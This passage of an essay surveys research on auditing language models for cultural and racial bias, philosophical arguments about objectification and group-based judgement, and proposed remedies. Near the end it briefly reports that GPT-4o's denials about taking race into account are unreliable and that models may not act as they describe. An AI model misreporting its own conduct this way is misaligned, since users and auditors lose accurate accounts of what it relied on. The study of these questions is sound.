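One reason for the disagreement is that the cues differ in how clearly they signal race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that said the user was Black. For Black names, the share was between 8.6% and 35.6%, depending on the list, and for earlier chats by Black users it was below 1%. If an audit uses names and finds no racial gap, the model may therefore mostly not have taken the user to be Black.

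The cues also change prompts in other ways. An earlier chat made the average prompt four to seven times as long and much more polite. OLMo 2 never predicted "Black" from dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for requests in African American English than for the same requests in standard English. The wording alone seems to have lowered the salaries, so a job applicant who writes in African American English gets a lower figure whether or not the model predicts their race.

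An audit with one list of names measures the effect of those names. To draw a conclusion about Black users from it, the auditor would need to know how often real users reveal their race through names, dialect, earlier chats or plain statements. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, along with the range. This also makes it harder for a company to pass an audit by choosing a convenient list of names.

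### When the answer format changes the score

Researchers call a model aligned with a culture when its answers reflect beliefs common in that culture. They usually test this by giving the model a survey. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked how much the results depend on the survey's presentation. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, which newer models have since replaced.

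In one test, models answered 180 questions on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. Neither change affects what the question means, but the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. One step on the scale is 0.33, so a model can reach 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

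The real shifts may have been larger than the reported effect sizes. The paper defines effect size as |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where μ is the average answer in each format and w is that format's share of the answers. If each format supplies half of the answers and the average moves from 0.40 to 0.60, the formula gives |0.20 − 0.30| = 0.10, half of the actual change.

However, the comparison is between how much the survey's format changes models' answers and how much people's answers differ between countries. The order and wording of options can change people's answers too, so showing that models are less stable than people would require giving people both versions of the survey.

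A second test shows how leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, using forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time, and all 11 countries scored 0.50.

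A model that chooses the neutral answer whenever one is available may still lean one way in a task that requires a choice, such as ranking aid requests. An audit should therefore use the test format that more closely resembles the decision the system will make.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few questions can represent a whole culture. They grouped countries by their scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy, then tried to recover those groups from fewer dimensions. The match was close to chance when they used only one or two. This held for the human data as well as the models' answers, so the problem lies with short questionnaires and not only with language models.

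Finally, they asked models to answer as people from particular countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt optimised by software, it was 1.94 times. Part of this gap may come from the method of comparison. If the human figures are national averages, as they appear to be, they fall between the points on the scale and close to one another. A real respondent has to pick one point, so they would also be some way from their own country's average.

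Khan and colleagues write that their results don't make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to break their own findings before publishing them.

### Benchmarks that flatten

A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. According to Mwesigwa, recent surveys show that most studies draw on methods such as the World Values Survey or the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, who defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind". Hofstede's method gives each country one number per dimension. A benchmark that rewards a model for reproducing Nigeria's number therefore rewards it for treating more than 200 million people as if they were all the same.

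*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology. Of these, 36% used nationality to mark the boundaries between cultures. The most commonly reported limitation was covering only a few cultures, and 12% of the papers reported that their data didn't allow for change.

The paper's sharpest criticism concerns benchmarks built from online text. Researchers collect statements of the form "in this group, people believe this" and test models on them. But people mostly write about customs they find worth mentioning, so these collections record what the writers think of a group. One of the paper's examples is Pittsburgh. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sports, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class. Many residents now work in hospitals and universities, but a model could score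 well on a Pittsburgh quiz by learning the old image.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that such methods can learn only stereotypes. That goes a little far if "stereotype" implies falsehood, because outsiders are sometimes right. The researchers accept that the datasets can be useful to someone who knows what they contain.

Chang (2026), in *Language Models as Measurement Apparatus for Culture*, argues more radically that the model, the data, the annotation and the evaluation all help constitute the culture they measure. Chang borrows the theorist Karen Barad's term "agential cut" for the boundary between an instrument and the thing it measures. Researchers draw that boundary whenever they design a study, but with language models it is blurred from the start, because the models have already been trained on much of the material they are supposed to measure. Chang's cases concern television and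 film dialogue. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, where prompts, answer formats and scoring rules reveal some tendencies and hide others.

GPT-4o gave neutral answers when it had one extra option, and the whole result disappeared, which supports a modest version of this argument. The stronger version, that there is nothing to find apart from the instrument, is harder to defend because Tonneau and colleagues' three name lists produced nearly identical shifts despite having few names in common. Chang doesn't reject measurement either, but asks researchers to treat each design choice as a deliberate commitment.

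People still need some fixed measure to compare anything. If the questions change every year, nobody can tell whether a new model is better than the last one or whether a repair worked. A company could also keep changing the test until its model passed. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly treats value surveys and similar tools as "partial windows" onto a culture, not full representations of it. Mwesigwa also accepts that cultures have things in common, following the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that communication between cultures would otherwise be impossible. Comparison is therefore legitimate, provided people also examine where and when a practice matters.

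*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmarks run over several exchanges, involve people and take account of context. It also argues that conflicting interpretations of a cultural work can be valid at once, so benchmarks shouldn't score answers against a single key. Scores from such benchmarks are harder to compare over time. An auditor can keep some comparability and some sensitivity to context by combining a core of fixed questions with a part that changes with the people involved.

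Free-text judgements are slow to read, but language models might help. Kommers, Hemment and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that these models can make cultural context legible on a very large scale. However, a model that drops cultural detail when it polishes a letter may also drop that detail when it summarises people's comments on the letter.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a narrower goal for much of this work, which they call localisation: the developer specifies the application and its users, and tests what matters for that use. A recipe app might offer ingredient substitutes that suit a particular cuisine, while a health service should be much more careful about adapting its advice to a patient's supposed culture.

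### A worked audit

A hypothetical British recipe assistant keeps notes on its users, and its operator wants to know whether it serves British Nigerians well. The figures in this example are invented.

A naive auditor asks an assistant for ten dinner ideas, then adds "My name is Ngozi" and asks again. Five of the ten dishes change, and the auditor concludes that the assistant profiles people by name. The auditor then removes the name and adds "Background: Nigerian" to the stored notes. The new list has four Nigerian dishes. A food survey found that British Nigerians eat Nigerian food at an average of 3.5 out of ten dinners, so the auditor calls this result culturally accurate. The auditor recommends deleting the names and keeping the background line.

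A second auditor sets up the test differently:

1. Forty British Nigerians each keep a diary of ten dinners. This is the human comparison sample.
2. Each of them writes a real request for ten dinner ideas, including their budget and the time they have.
3. The auditor runs each request on its own, in three paraphrases, and with a neutral stored line ("Joined in March").
4. The auditor runs it again with four kinds of cue.
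5. Each participant sees all the dishes from their own lists in random order, without knowing which list they came from, and marks the ones they would cook.

The neutral line is there because a paraphrase rewords a request without adding anything to it, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that a stored note may change the answers whatever it contains.

| Version of the request | Dishes changed, out of 10 | Nigerian dishes | Dishes the person would cook |
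|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Paraphrases (average of three) | 4.6 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Neutral stored line | 4.9 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Nigerian first name | 5.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Request in Nigerian English | 5.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Earlier chat about a wedding in Lagos | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| "Background: Nigerian" | 7.1 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The name changes five dishes on average, and the neutral line changes 4.9. To check whether the difference of 0.1 could be due to chance, the auditor runs a permutation test, this time shuffling the labels "name" and "neutral line" within each participant's pair of lists. In about two thirds of 10,000 shuffles, the average gap is at least as large as the real one. The test provides no evidence that names matter here, although a sample of 40 could miss a small effect.

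The background line, by contrast, gives 10 people two more dishes they would cook than the neutral line does, makes no difference to 6, and leaves 16 with two fewer and 8 with three fewer. The average change is (10 × 2 − 16 × 2 − 8 × 3)/40 = −0.9 dishes. When the program shuffles the labels for this comparison, fewer than 1 in 100 rounds produce an average change that large in either direction. The auditor named this as the main comparison in advance, so it wasn't chosen for having the most dramatic result.

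The first auditor approved the background line because four Nigerian dishes is close to the group's average of 3.5. But the diaries range from zero to nine Nigerian dinners, while almost every list contains three to five, so the line makes the lists match the group's average better but fit most of its members worse. The second auditor therefore reaches the opposite conclusion, that the names can stay and the background line is the problem.

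Twelve other British Nigerians then review the lists that used the background line. Five approve of them, four would approve only if the user had asked for Nigerian food, and three object. One of the three has family from Kano, in the north. He points out that the lists are full of egusi soup and pounded yam but never include tuwo shinkafa, a northern dish of soft rice. The lists are narrow even as a picture of Nigerian cooking, and the earlier counts did not show this because they counted every Nigerian dish the same way.

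A woman who approves of the lists has a different complaint, that "Would you cook this?" was the wrong question for her. She seldom cooks Nigerian food and would have left most of these dishes unmarked, but she likes seeing them because her mother never taught her to make them. The auditor should publish the split with the reasons behind it. Reporting only that nine of the twelve accept the background line in some form would be accurate, but it would leave out the missing northern food and her reason for wanting the lists.

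## Whether sorting people into categories objectifies them

The man from Kano and the woman whose mother never taught her to make egusi soup had opposite views of the same sort of list. More measurement wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is partly about how a system should treat people. The man could press his complaint by calling the lists objectifying. That is a serious word, and the philosophers who defined it precisely were mostly writing about how men see and use women.

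Their work draws on Immanuel Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin used a version of it to argue against pornography. Nussbaum's *Objectification* (1995) identified seven ways of treating a person as an object. The philosopher Rae Langton added three more in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* lists after Nussbaum's. Langton's three are the last rows of this table, and the right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent in an AI system.

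| Feature | The objectifier treats a person as | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool for the objectifier's purposes | A feed that ranks posts to hold attention |
| Denial of autonomy | Lacking self-determination | A feed that disregards "show me less of this" |
| Inertness | Lacking agency, and perhaps activity | None |
| Fungibility | Interchangeable with others of the type, or with other things | One answer for everyone with the same demographic profile |
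| Violability | Something that others may break or break into | None, without stretching the word |
| Ownership | Something that people can buy and sell | Trade in profiles, though not in people |
| Denial of subjectivity | Something whose experience and feelings don't count | A profile that overrides what the user says |
| Reduction to body | Identical with a body or its parts | Software that sorts people by photographs |
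| Reduction to appearance | Mainly how they look or sound | The same software |
| Silencing | Unable to speak | Simulated respondents in place of real ones |

Nussbaum compares a ballpoint pen with a Monet painting. We treat the pen as having no feelings and as replaceable by any other pen. The painting also has no feelings, and someone owns it, but another canvas couldn't replace it. The features of objectification therefore don't always occur together. Nussbaum calls objectification a loose "cluster-term" because one feature is sometimes enough, though more often several are present, and she declines to give an exact rule. This makes it easy to find a feature that fits a piece of software, but hard to tell how much that shows about whether the software objectifies people.

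### Where the features fit

Sorting people into categories treats them as fungible, or interchangeable, almost by definition. A model given only the demographic profile of the Serbian clerk in the survey experiment would have no basis for answering differently if another clerk of the same age and class took his place.

But planning a bus timetable also involves treating people as fungible, or interchangeable. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, points out that fairness can require treating people as numbers, as when a teacher marks exams anonymously or a busy delicatessen hands out tickets. Nussbaum thinks we can treat people as interchangeable and still respect their autonomy. The clerk has a stronger complaint if he has said what he thinks about elections and the system keeps answering as though he were interchangeable with any other clerk.

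The people who label data for AI systems may have a stronger claim to being objectified than the people who use those systems. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (Bender, 2024) describes crowdwork platforms that hide each worker behind an ID, which encourages clients to treat workers as interchangeable software components. This resembles Nussbaum's reading of Marx, in which capitalists treat workers as exchangeable with other workers and at times with machines.

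Some chatbot failures look like denial of subjectivity. In the scripted chats of Neplenbroek and colleagues, for example, users' hobbies sometimes outweighed the gender they had stated. Suchitra's case is a weaker example because Claude may never have received the note with Eva Maria's name in it, and losing what someone said is different from treating it as though it didn't matter.

An engagement-driven feed responds closely to the feelings people show in their behaviour, since an angry reader may stay longer. Nussbaum recognises that someone who uses another person as a tool may have to take account of that person's experiences to achieve their purpose. If a company is accused of treating people as instruments, demonstrating how well its software reads their moods therefore does not answer the accusation, and may strengthen it.

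Using a person as an instrument isn't always wrong, either. Nussbaum sees nothing bad in using her lover's stomach as a pillow if he consents or wouldn't mind, it doesn't hurt him, and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. She objects to treating someone merely or primarily as an instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lina Papadaki finds Nussbaum's list of ways to objectify a person too broad. If every use of a person counts, we objectify the taxi driver who takes us home. A shoe shop that profiles its customers to sell them shoes uses them in roughly the way a passenger uses a taxi driver.

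Twitter's ranked timeline is harder to excuse. It kept people on the site for longer but chose political posts they wanted less. A company fails the pillow test if it knows its users would rather not see something and shows it to them because it holds their attention. But the difference Milli and colleagues found was small, and their study doesn't show that anyone at Twitter knew about it.

A firm that asks a language model what blind people think, instead of asking them, treats blind people as if they couldn't speak, which Langton calls silencing. The model's answers may be closer to what sighted people imagine blind people think, as Wang and colleagues found.

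Reduction to body and reduction to appearance apply mainly to software that works from pictures or video. Bender argues that classifying people by race or gender from their looks objectifies them, because it flattens their identities into categories that others falsely imagine to be fixed and visible. In Bender's view, the picture doesn't contain the necessary information. That makes the classification an error, but an error about someone isn't enough to objectify them. The argument is more convincing with the further premise that the process never considers the person's own account of their identity.

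Inertness doesn't fit, because recommender systems depend on what people do. A company can sell a profile, but the person it describes can still close the account. Nussbaum does see a kind of ownership in Marx's factory, where workers lose the product of their labour, the thing that is most their own, but it isn't obvious that a record of songs played is nearly as central to a person's life.

### A system has no attitudes

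A simpler reason to reject the whole charge is that objectifying someone seems to involve regarding them in a certain way, and a table of numbers doesn't regard anybody. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues in a book on discrimination that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because of an attitude of disrespect for people's personhood. Matrix factorisation has no attitudes. Philosophers dispute whether large language models have anything like them, but it would be odd if we had to settle that dispute before judging a user's complaint.

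One reply is that somebody designed the system and somebody chose to use it. Bender recommends asking those people why they framed the task as they did and whose interests it serves. This reply is strongest when they know what their system does. The operator who added "Background: Nigerian" to the recipe notes probably meant to be helpful, and was thoughtless at worst. But if the operator then reads in the audit that 24 of the 40 participants got fewer dishes they would cook, and keeps the line because changing it costs money, that decision expresses an attitude toward those 24 people.

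Another reply is that a practice can itself objectify people. Nussbaum notes that slavery makes people into tools even when an owner and a slave are friends. She also separates what one character in a novel does to another from what the text does as a whole, and borrows the critic Wayne Booth's term "implied author" for the outlook a text conveys, whatever its real author was like. This distinction is useful for machine-written stories, because a reader can object to the outlook of the story about Juan and his Spanish class without supposing that Claude 2.0 looked down on Mexicans.

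Jütten (2016) goes further in *Sexual Objectification*, arguing that to objectify women sexually is to impose a social meaning on them that marks them as objects for use. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Linda LeMoncheck, a husband assumes that his wife owes him sex. Jütten argues that the assumption wrongs her even if the husband always falls asleep before acting on it. Where such meanings already circulate, merely using a woman for sex imposes the status of an object on her, whether or not the user intends it.

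For Jütten, part of the harm of objectification is to self-presentation. People choose what to show of themselves, and they need others to recognise that they are doing so. A chatbot that assumes a user's background before the user mentions it interferes with this, usually without the user seeing it. But Jütten writes only about women, and his argument applies only when people are presented as there to be used. "Nigerians eat egusi soup" is a narrow picture of Nigerians, but it doesn't present them as serving any purpose. The stories that repeatedly cast people from countries such as Haiti and Kenya as the patients of American doctors come closer, though they present those people as there to be helped, not used.

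Another reply is based on the effects of objectification. The philosopher Sandra Bartky argued that women learn to see their own bodies as an anonymous onlooker would, and that the pressure to do so comes from people in general rather than any one person. If she is right, someone can be objectified without an identifiable objectifier.

Langton and the philosopher Sally Haslanger describe a related effect, in which the world changes to fit a belief. Haslanger sets four conditions for A to objectify B:

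- A views and treats B as an object for satisfying A's desire.
- Where A wants B to have some property, A forces B to have it.
- A believes that B has the property.
- A believes that B has it by nature.

Langton adds that the belief in the third condition can be true for the wrong reason, because people with power have made it true. The feedback loop in the five-user example had a similar effect on the fan of regional folk, whose viewing came to match the prediction. The program had no desires and no view of anyone's nature, so it doesn't meet Haslanger's conditions. A manager who reads the log and concludes that these viewers are drama people by nature might meet the last two. Simulations show that recommendations can shift what listeners play, but they don't show that recommendations change how listeners see themselves.

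### Experiences that nobody can compare

Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl describe a different effect in *Algorithmic Profiling as a Source of Hermeneutical Injustice* (2024). The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people can't make sense of an important part of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which had no name until women in the 1970s met and compared what had happened to them.

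Milano and Prunkl argue that profiling makes such comparisons harder. Each person sees their own advertisements, offers and recommendations, and can't easily find out what anyone else saw. They call this epistemic fragmentation. A Black student whose university list leans towards agricultural programmes sees only that list, so she can't tell whether it reflects her grades, her hobbies or her race, and she may not suspect that anything needs explaining.

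People seldom saw each other's loan offers before computers, and anyone can now post a screenshot. But a screenshot is weaker evidence than it seems when rewording a request changes half the results, and few users can run the thousands of prompts that an audit needs. Fragmentation isn't on Nussbaum's or Langton's list of the features of objectification, but it matters here because it can hide the pattern that someone would need to see before making a charge of objectification.

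### The German object formula

German courts have used a test of this kind to decide cases. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 1956 the legal scholar Günter Dürig proposed the object formula, which holds that an act violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Treating a person as a replaceable quantity is nearly the same as what Nussbaum calls fungibility.

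The Federal Constitutional Court took up the idea in a 1969 decision about a compulsory sample survey. It held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, because that would treat the person as a thing open to inventory. It still allowed the survey, whose disputed questions were about holidays and trips. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, the court added that the formula gives only general guidance, since everyone is at times the object of circumstances and of laws they have to obey. In 2006 it applied the formula to a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, and held that the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects.

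Writers on automated profiling use the formula to argue that a person becomes the object of a procedure when software calculates a refusal from a profile and she has no chance to be heard. Some lawyers see the same idea behind European limits on fully automated decisions. The argument has the advantage of not requiring the software to think anything about the applicant, because it concerns what an institution does to her.

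The object formula suits categories used by welfare offices and police databases much better than those used for playlists. Dignity under Germany's Basic Law is absolute, so no benefit can outweigh a violation. If a court found a violation in every crude category, it would have to strike down even routine ones, such as those on tax forms. The formula also binds the state directly and companies at most indirectly. In disputes about personal data, the Federal Constitutional Court has relied mainly on a more flexible right to decide how others use information about oneself, which it set out in a 1983 case about the census.

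### Judging a person by a group

Failing to treat someone as an individual is a more modest charge than objectifying them, and may be easier to prove. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, ties it to autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. Beeghly quotes the two conditions in his account. The character condition requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her life through her choices. The agency condition requires that predictions about her choices not disparage her capacity to make them. In Beeghly's example, the agency condition allows someone to expect a woman at a party to pick up a baby because women often do, but not because they believe biology leaves her no choice.

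Eidelson argues that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts, including facts about race. If racial bias has distorted the indicators in a college application, a reader who ignores the applicant's race will misjudge what she achieved. Using group information becomes wrong, in his view, when it crowds out evidence of a person's own choices, as when an employer rejects a man for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has changed.

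A chatbot that has only a demographic profile passes the character condition, because it has no evidence of the person's self-defining choices to weigh. GPT-4o comes closer to failing, because it made poor use of 200 statements that a person had endorsed. But survey answers only loosely count as self-defining choices, and using evidence badly isn't the same as disrespecting it.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a simpler rule, to use all the relevant information reasonably available. Beeghly tests it on a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks they are degenerates. He may be using all the information he has, but he still wrongs them. Similarly, a language model that learned about a people mainly from hostile outsiders can use all the information it has and still produce an insult. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals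 explains only part of what is wrong with stereotyping.

Other philosophers doubt that the complaint has any force, because every prediction generalises. In *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie". This is evidence that they are a couple only because people usually keep the word for their partners, even though it seems to be evidence about those two individuals. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do from a group they can be assigned to. By that definition, people who liked the same 25 films are a group, just as women are.

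The objection that all such predictions generalise from groups is less damaging to Eidelson's account than to the slogan about treating people as individuals. A recommender generalises whether it uses a woman's gender or the 25 films she chose, but only the films reflect her choices. If it lets "gender is female" outweigh the films, it gives those choices too little weight.

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it and the evidence supports it. Suppose a waiter reads that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black man at his table will tip badly. On Basu's view, the waiter wrongs the man even if the prediction comes true. An unjust society can produce evidence for racist beliefs, so their accuracy does not excuse them.

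One objection is that people can't simply choose what to believe. Another is that many group-based beliefs are harmless, like that of Beeghly's lost child in a grocery store, who expects help from a stranger in uniform. Basu's argument is about racist beliefs and doesn't have to imply that the child does anything wrong, but then something besides the use of group statistics must explain why racist beliefs are wrong and the child's isn't. The no-attitudes problem also applies fully when the argument is extended to software. If the wrong consists in believing something, a program without beliefs can't commit it, but a recruiter who believes the program's score can.

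### When ignoring identity is disrespectful

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) argues that competent judgement often requires taking identity into account, whereas much of the worry about categories assumes that the danger is using identity too much. In one of the paper's examples, a parent asks a model to help describe a child's behaviour to a clinician. Gender affects how a child shows distress, how teachers interpret it and how readily clinicians consider autism or ADHD. A system that ignores gender may repeat an old failure to recognise these conditions while appearing objective. A more ordinary example from the paper is an email making a counteroffer, where the right degree of directness can differ sharply between Japanese, Iranian and Italian settings.

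They argue that removing identity doesn't produce neutrality, because identity "shifts into proxies and defaults". Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that default recommendations resemble those for White users supports this. They also argue that companies might prefer to ignore identity because a stereotype brings immediate criticism, while the harms of leaving identity out are spread thinly over many people. When they interviewed chatbots, versions of Claude 3 at first resisted attending to social identity and stressed treating each person as a unique individual.

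Treating someone like any other user can also be disrespectful, as when the woman who told the assistant she keeps halal got a recipe for mussels in white wine. That response seems to involve fungibility and denial of subjectivity, which also fit stereotyping. Eidelson would object as well, because keeping halal is the kind of commitment that the character condition protects.

Dunivin and colleagues propose "bias negotiation" as an alternative to having models apply cultural caricatures. In this procedure, the model considers which identities might be relevant, states which it is relying on and why, requests missing context, and expresses its uncertainty in a way that invites correction. Their evidence that models can do this is mixed. GPT-4 was better at inferring reviewers' identities from online reviews of doctors when it was prompted to draw on its picture of how men and women express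 emotion. This shows that the picture contains real information, but many reviewers would rather a system didn't infer who they are. In the interviews, the chatbots often described group tendencies as probabilities and invited correction, but they also avoided hard trade-offs, applied principles inconsistently and resorted to generic talk about fairness.

Interviews can't show whether a model behaves as it describes, and GPT-4o's unreliable denials about race are a reason to doubt that models do. A note saying "I took your religion into account here" gives the woman who keeps halal something to correct only if the note is true.

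## Ways to preserve individual and cultural detail

A truthful note lets the woman who keeps halal correct an answer after she has received it, but developers can also act earlier, when they collect data, train the model or write the prompt. They need to work at more than one stage because a suitable answer depends on both the recipes the model has learned and the dietary details in her profile.

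### Data and who controls it

Hakka is a Chinese language with several regional varieties, spoken by a minority in Taiwan. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chen-Chi Chang, 2026) uses Hakka to examine how AI might affect a minority language. A chatbot may be listed as supporting Hakka but still spell it inconsistently and mix in Mandarin words, so that a speaker switches to Mandarin to get anything done. Adding data can fix these problems but still lose detail, for example if most of the new texts are official documents in one variety.

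Chang proposes four changes. Collections of recordings and texts should note the place, period and community each item comes from. Models should keep to the variety of Hakka a user asks for. Services should be good enough for everyday tasks. Hakka speakers should have the authority to decide what developers collect, which outputs count as errors, and who may reuse the material.

Chang tested none of this on Hakka. The paper offers eight propositions for others to investigate. It also cites national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that link the decline of Hakka to television, migration out of Hakka areas and marriage between Hakka and non-Hakka people, so AI would add to existing causes. In experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, which Chang also cites, web search improved models' factual knowledge of cultures but did not make their answers seem more culturally familiar, and it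 sometimes led to more stereotypical judgements.

The sixth proposition is the most useful one to test. It predicts that among systems with equally good data and models, those that give a community authority over evaluation and correction will find and repair more culturally important errors. The eighth is weaker because one of its predictions, that services which preserve community decision rights will show more "participatory control", is close to true by definition. Chang warns against counting the same feature as both the remedy and its effect.

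The paper also sensibly advises that a measure of cultural preservation shouldn't count a text that had no cultural markers as one that kept them all. The study of polished English may have made this mistake.

Giving a community control means deciding who speaks for it. Chang accepts that recognised experts, speakers of dominant varieties and people with better access to technology may have too much influence. Suppose a panel has nine speakers of the Sixian variety and three of Hailu. If members vote for their own variety's word, the Sixian word always wins and the dataset loses the Hailu one. Mushkani's street project lost its neutral answers to majority voting in much the same way. The panel could record both words and label their varieties, but the chatbot would still have to choose when a user doesn't specify. Chang distinguishes between changes that users request and changes that a system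 imposes. On that basis, the chatbot should reply in Hailu to someone who writes in Hailu, and use a standard form when a user asks for one.

This work takes time and money. A community with real authority over its material can also refuse to share it, which could leave a member who wanted a Hakka chatbot without one.

### Asking in several languages

A cheaper remedy changes only the prompt. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, put the same question to a model in English, Chinese and Japanese:

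1. They translate the question and add a cue to each version, such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant".
2. The model answers each version separately.
3. Another model translates the answers into English, and the researchers join them together.

The study used 105 requests for names of people in a profession, such as writers or singers, and a set of moral statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators agreed with. The baseline was three English paraphrases of each question. The table gives normalised entropy, where 0 means no variety. The figures for names are averages over nationality, ethnicity and region. "Best alternative" is the best of the other methods tested, such as raising the temperature or adding personas unrelated to culture.

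| Model | Names: English | Names: best alternative | Names: three languages | Agreement: English | Agreement: best alternative | Agreement: three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.315 | 0.378 | 0.415 | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.426 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.190 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.359 | 0.428 | 0.048 | 0.122 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.427 | 0.064 | 0.164 | 0.469 |

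The gains on moral statements are large in relative terms, but the starting values were near zero. With only three answers to a statement, the entropy is zero if all three agree and close to 1 if they split two to one. GPT-4o's average entropy of 0.247 therefore means that its answers split on about a quarter of the statements, up from about 8%. If a share p of people agree with a statement, three people chosen at random will split with a probability of 3 × p × (1 − p). For these statements, that probability is at least 56%, which is higher than even Llama 3.1 8B's split rate.

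A more varied list is useful only if the people on it exist. The researchers had annotators search for 105 Chinese names sampled from each version of the method. When the prompt was in English with a Chinese-speaking cue, 77 names belonged to real people in the right profession, compared with 92 when the prompt was in Chinese.

Every request needs three answers plus translation, so it costs at least three times as much. Accuracy on school maths problems also fell by around 5% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The entropy score can rise even when each of the three answers is as narrow as before. For example, a list of ten famous Americans, ten famous Chinese people and ten famous Japanese people is diverse, but it doesn't help someone who wanted Malian blues singers.

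### A persona is not a substitute for a language

Developers often take a shortcut and ask a model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same advice as having the model write in that language and translating the result. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and used 12 other languages and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models had to choose what the person should do:

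| Recommended action (%) | English, no persona | Native-speaker persona | Written in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the other person | 34.1 | 32.3 | 28.8 |
| Redirect, for example through compromise | 52.0 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| Disengage | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The persona reduced confrontation by 1.8 percentage points, only about a third of the 5.3-point reduction from writing in the language. In open-ended advice, personas led to warmer and more sociable wording but less help with planning what to do. The main patterns held when Won and Hu kept only the best-translated questions, and a second model acting as judge mostly agreed with the first.

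Neither method's output was compared with real speakers' advice, so the larger change isn't necessarily the better one. A model that associates Korean with avoiding conflict could be applying a stereotype, even if its Korean is fluent. Won and Hu also point out that the description "a native Korean speaker" doesn't specify region, class, age or gender. The tests that replaced identity labels with names did compare models' answers with real people's.

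### Training a model to recognise culture

Training models on survey data only partly reduces their tendency to default to Western norms, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025). Models can also fail to apply a norm they have been given. The paper cites a test using stories from 75 countries in which the best model, Mistral 7B, was right about 82% of the time even when the prompt included the relevant norm, while people were right about 95% of the time.

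Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, describe a more ambitious attempt, which adds several components to the open model Qwen3-32B:

1. The system separates the task from explicit cultural terms, such as idioms and honorifics, and from subtler signals, such as tone and indirectness.
2. Training moves the representations of similar texts from the same culture closer together and pushes those from different cultures apart. The labels come from information such as language or region.
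3. Specialised parts of the network combine these signals into an internal cultural profile.
4. The system drafts an answer, estimates which culture the draft reflects, and revises it once if the estimate is too far from the profile.

CALM identified hate speech, as judged by people in five English-speaking countries, with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4. On true-or-false statements about customs around the world, its F1 score was 89.1, below GPT-4's 93.1. It easily beat Llama 2 and Vicuna, but those are much older models. The main results also don't include CALM's underlying model, Qwen3-32B, without the additions. Removing the component that builds the cultural profile lowered the F1 score to 80.1, so it seems to contribute. Running the system takes more than 67 GB of graphics memory, nearly all of it for the underlying model.

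The benchmarks don't show whether users get better answers, and the design gives some reason to doubt that they do. The second step rewards the model for making people from one culture look alike and people from different cultures look different, a pattern language models already exaggerate. The fourth step compares the answer with the profile the system assigned, so it can't detect a wrong profile. If a user doesn't fit the profile, the check could replace a suitable answer with a typical one.

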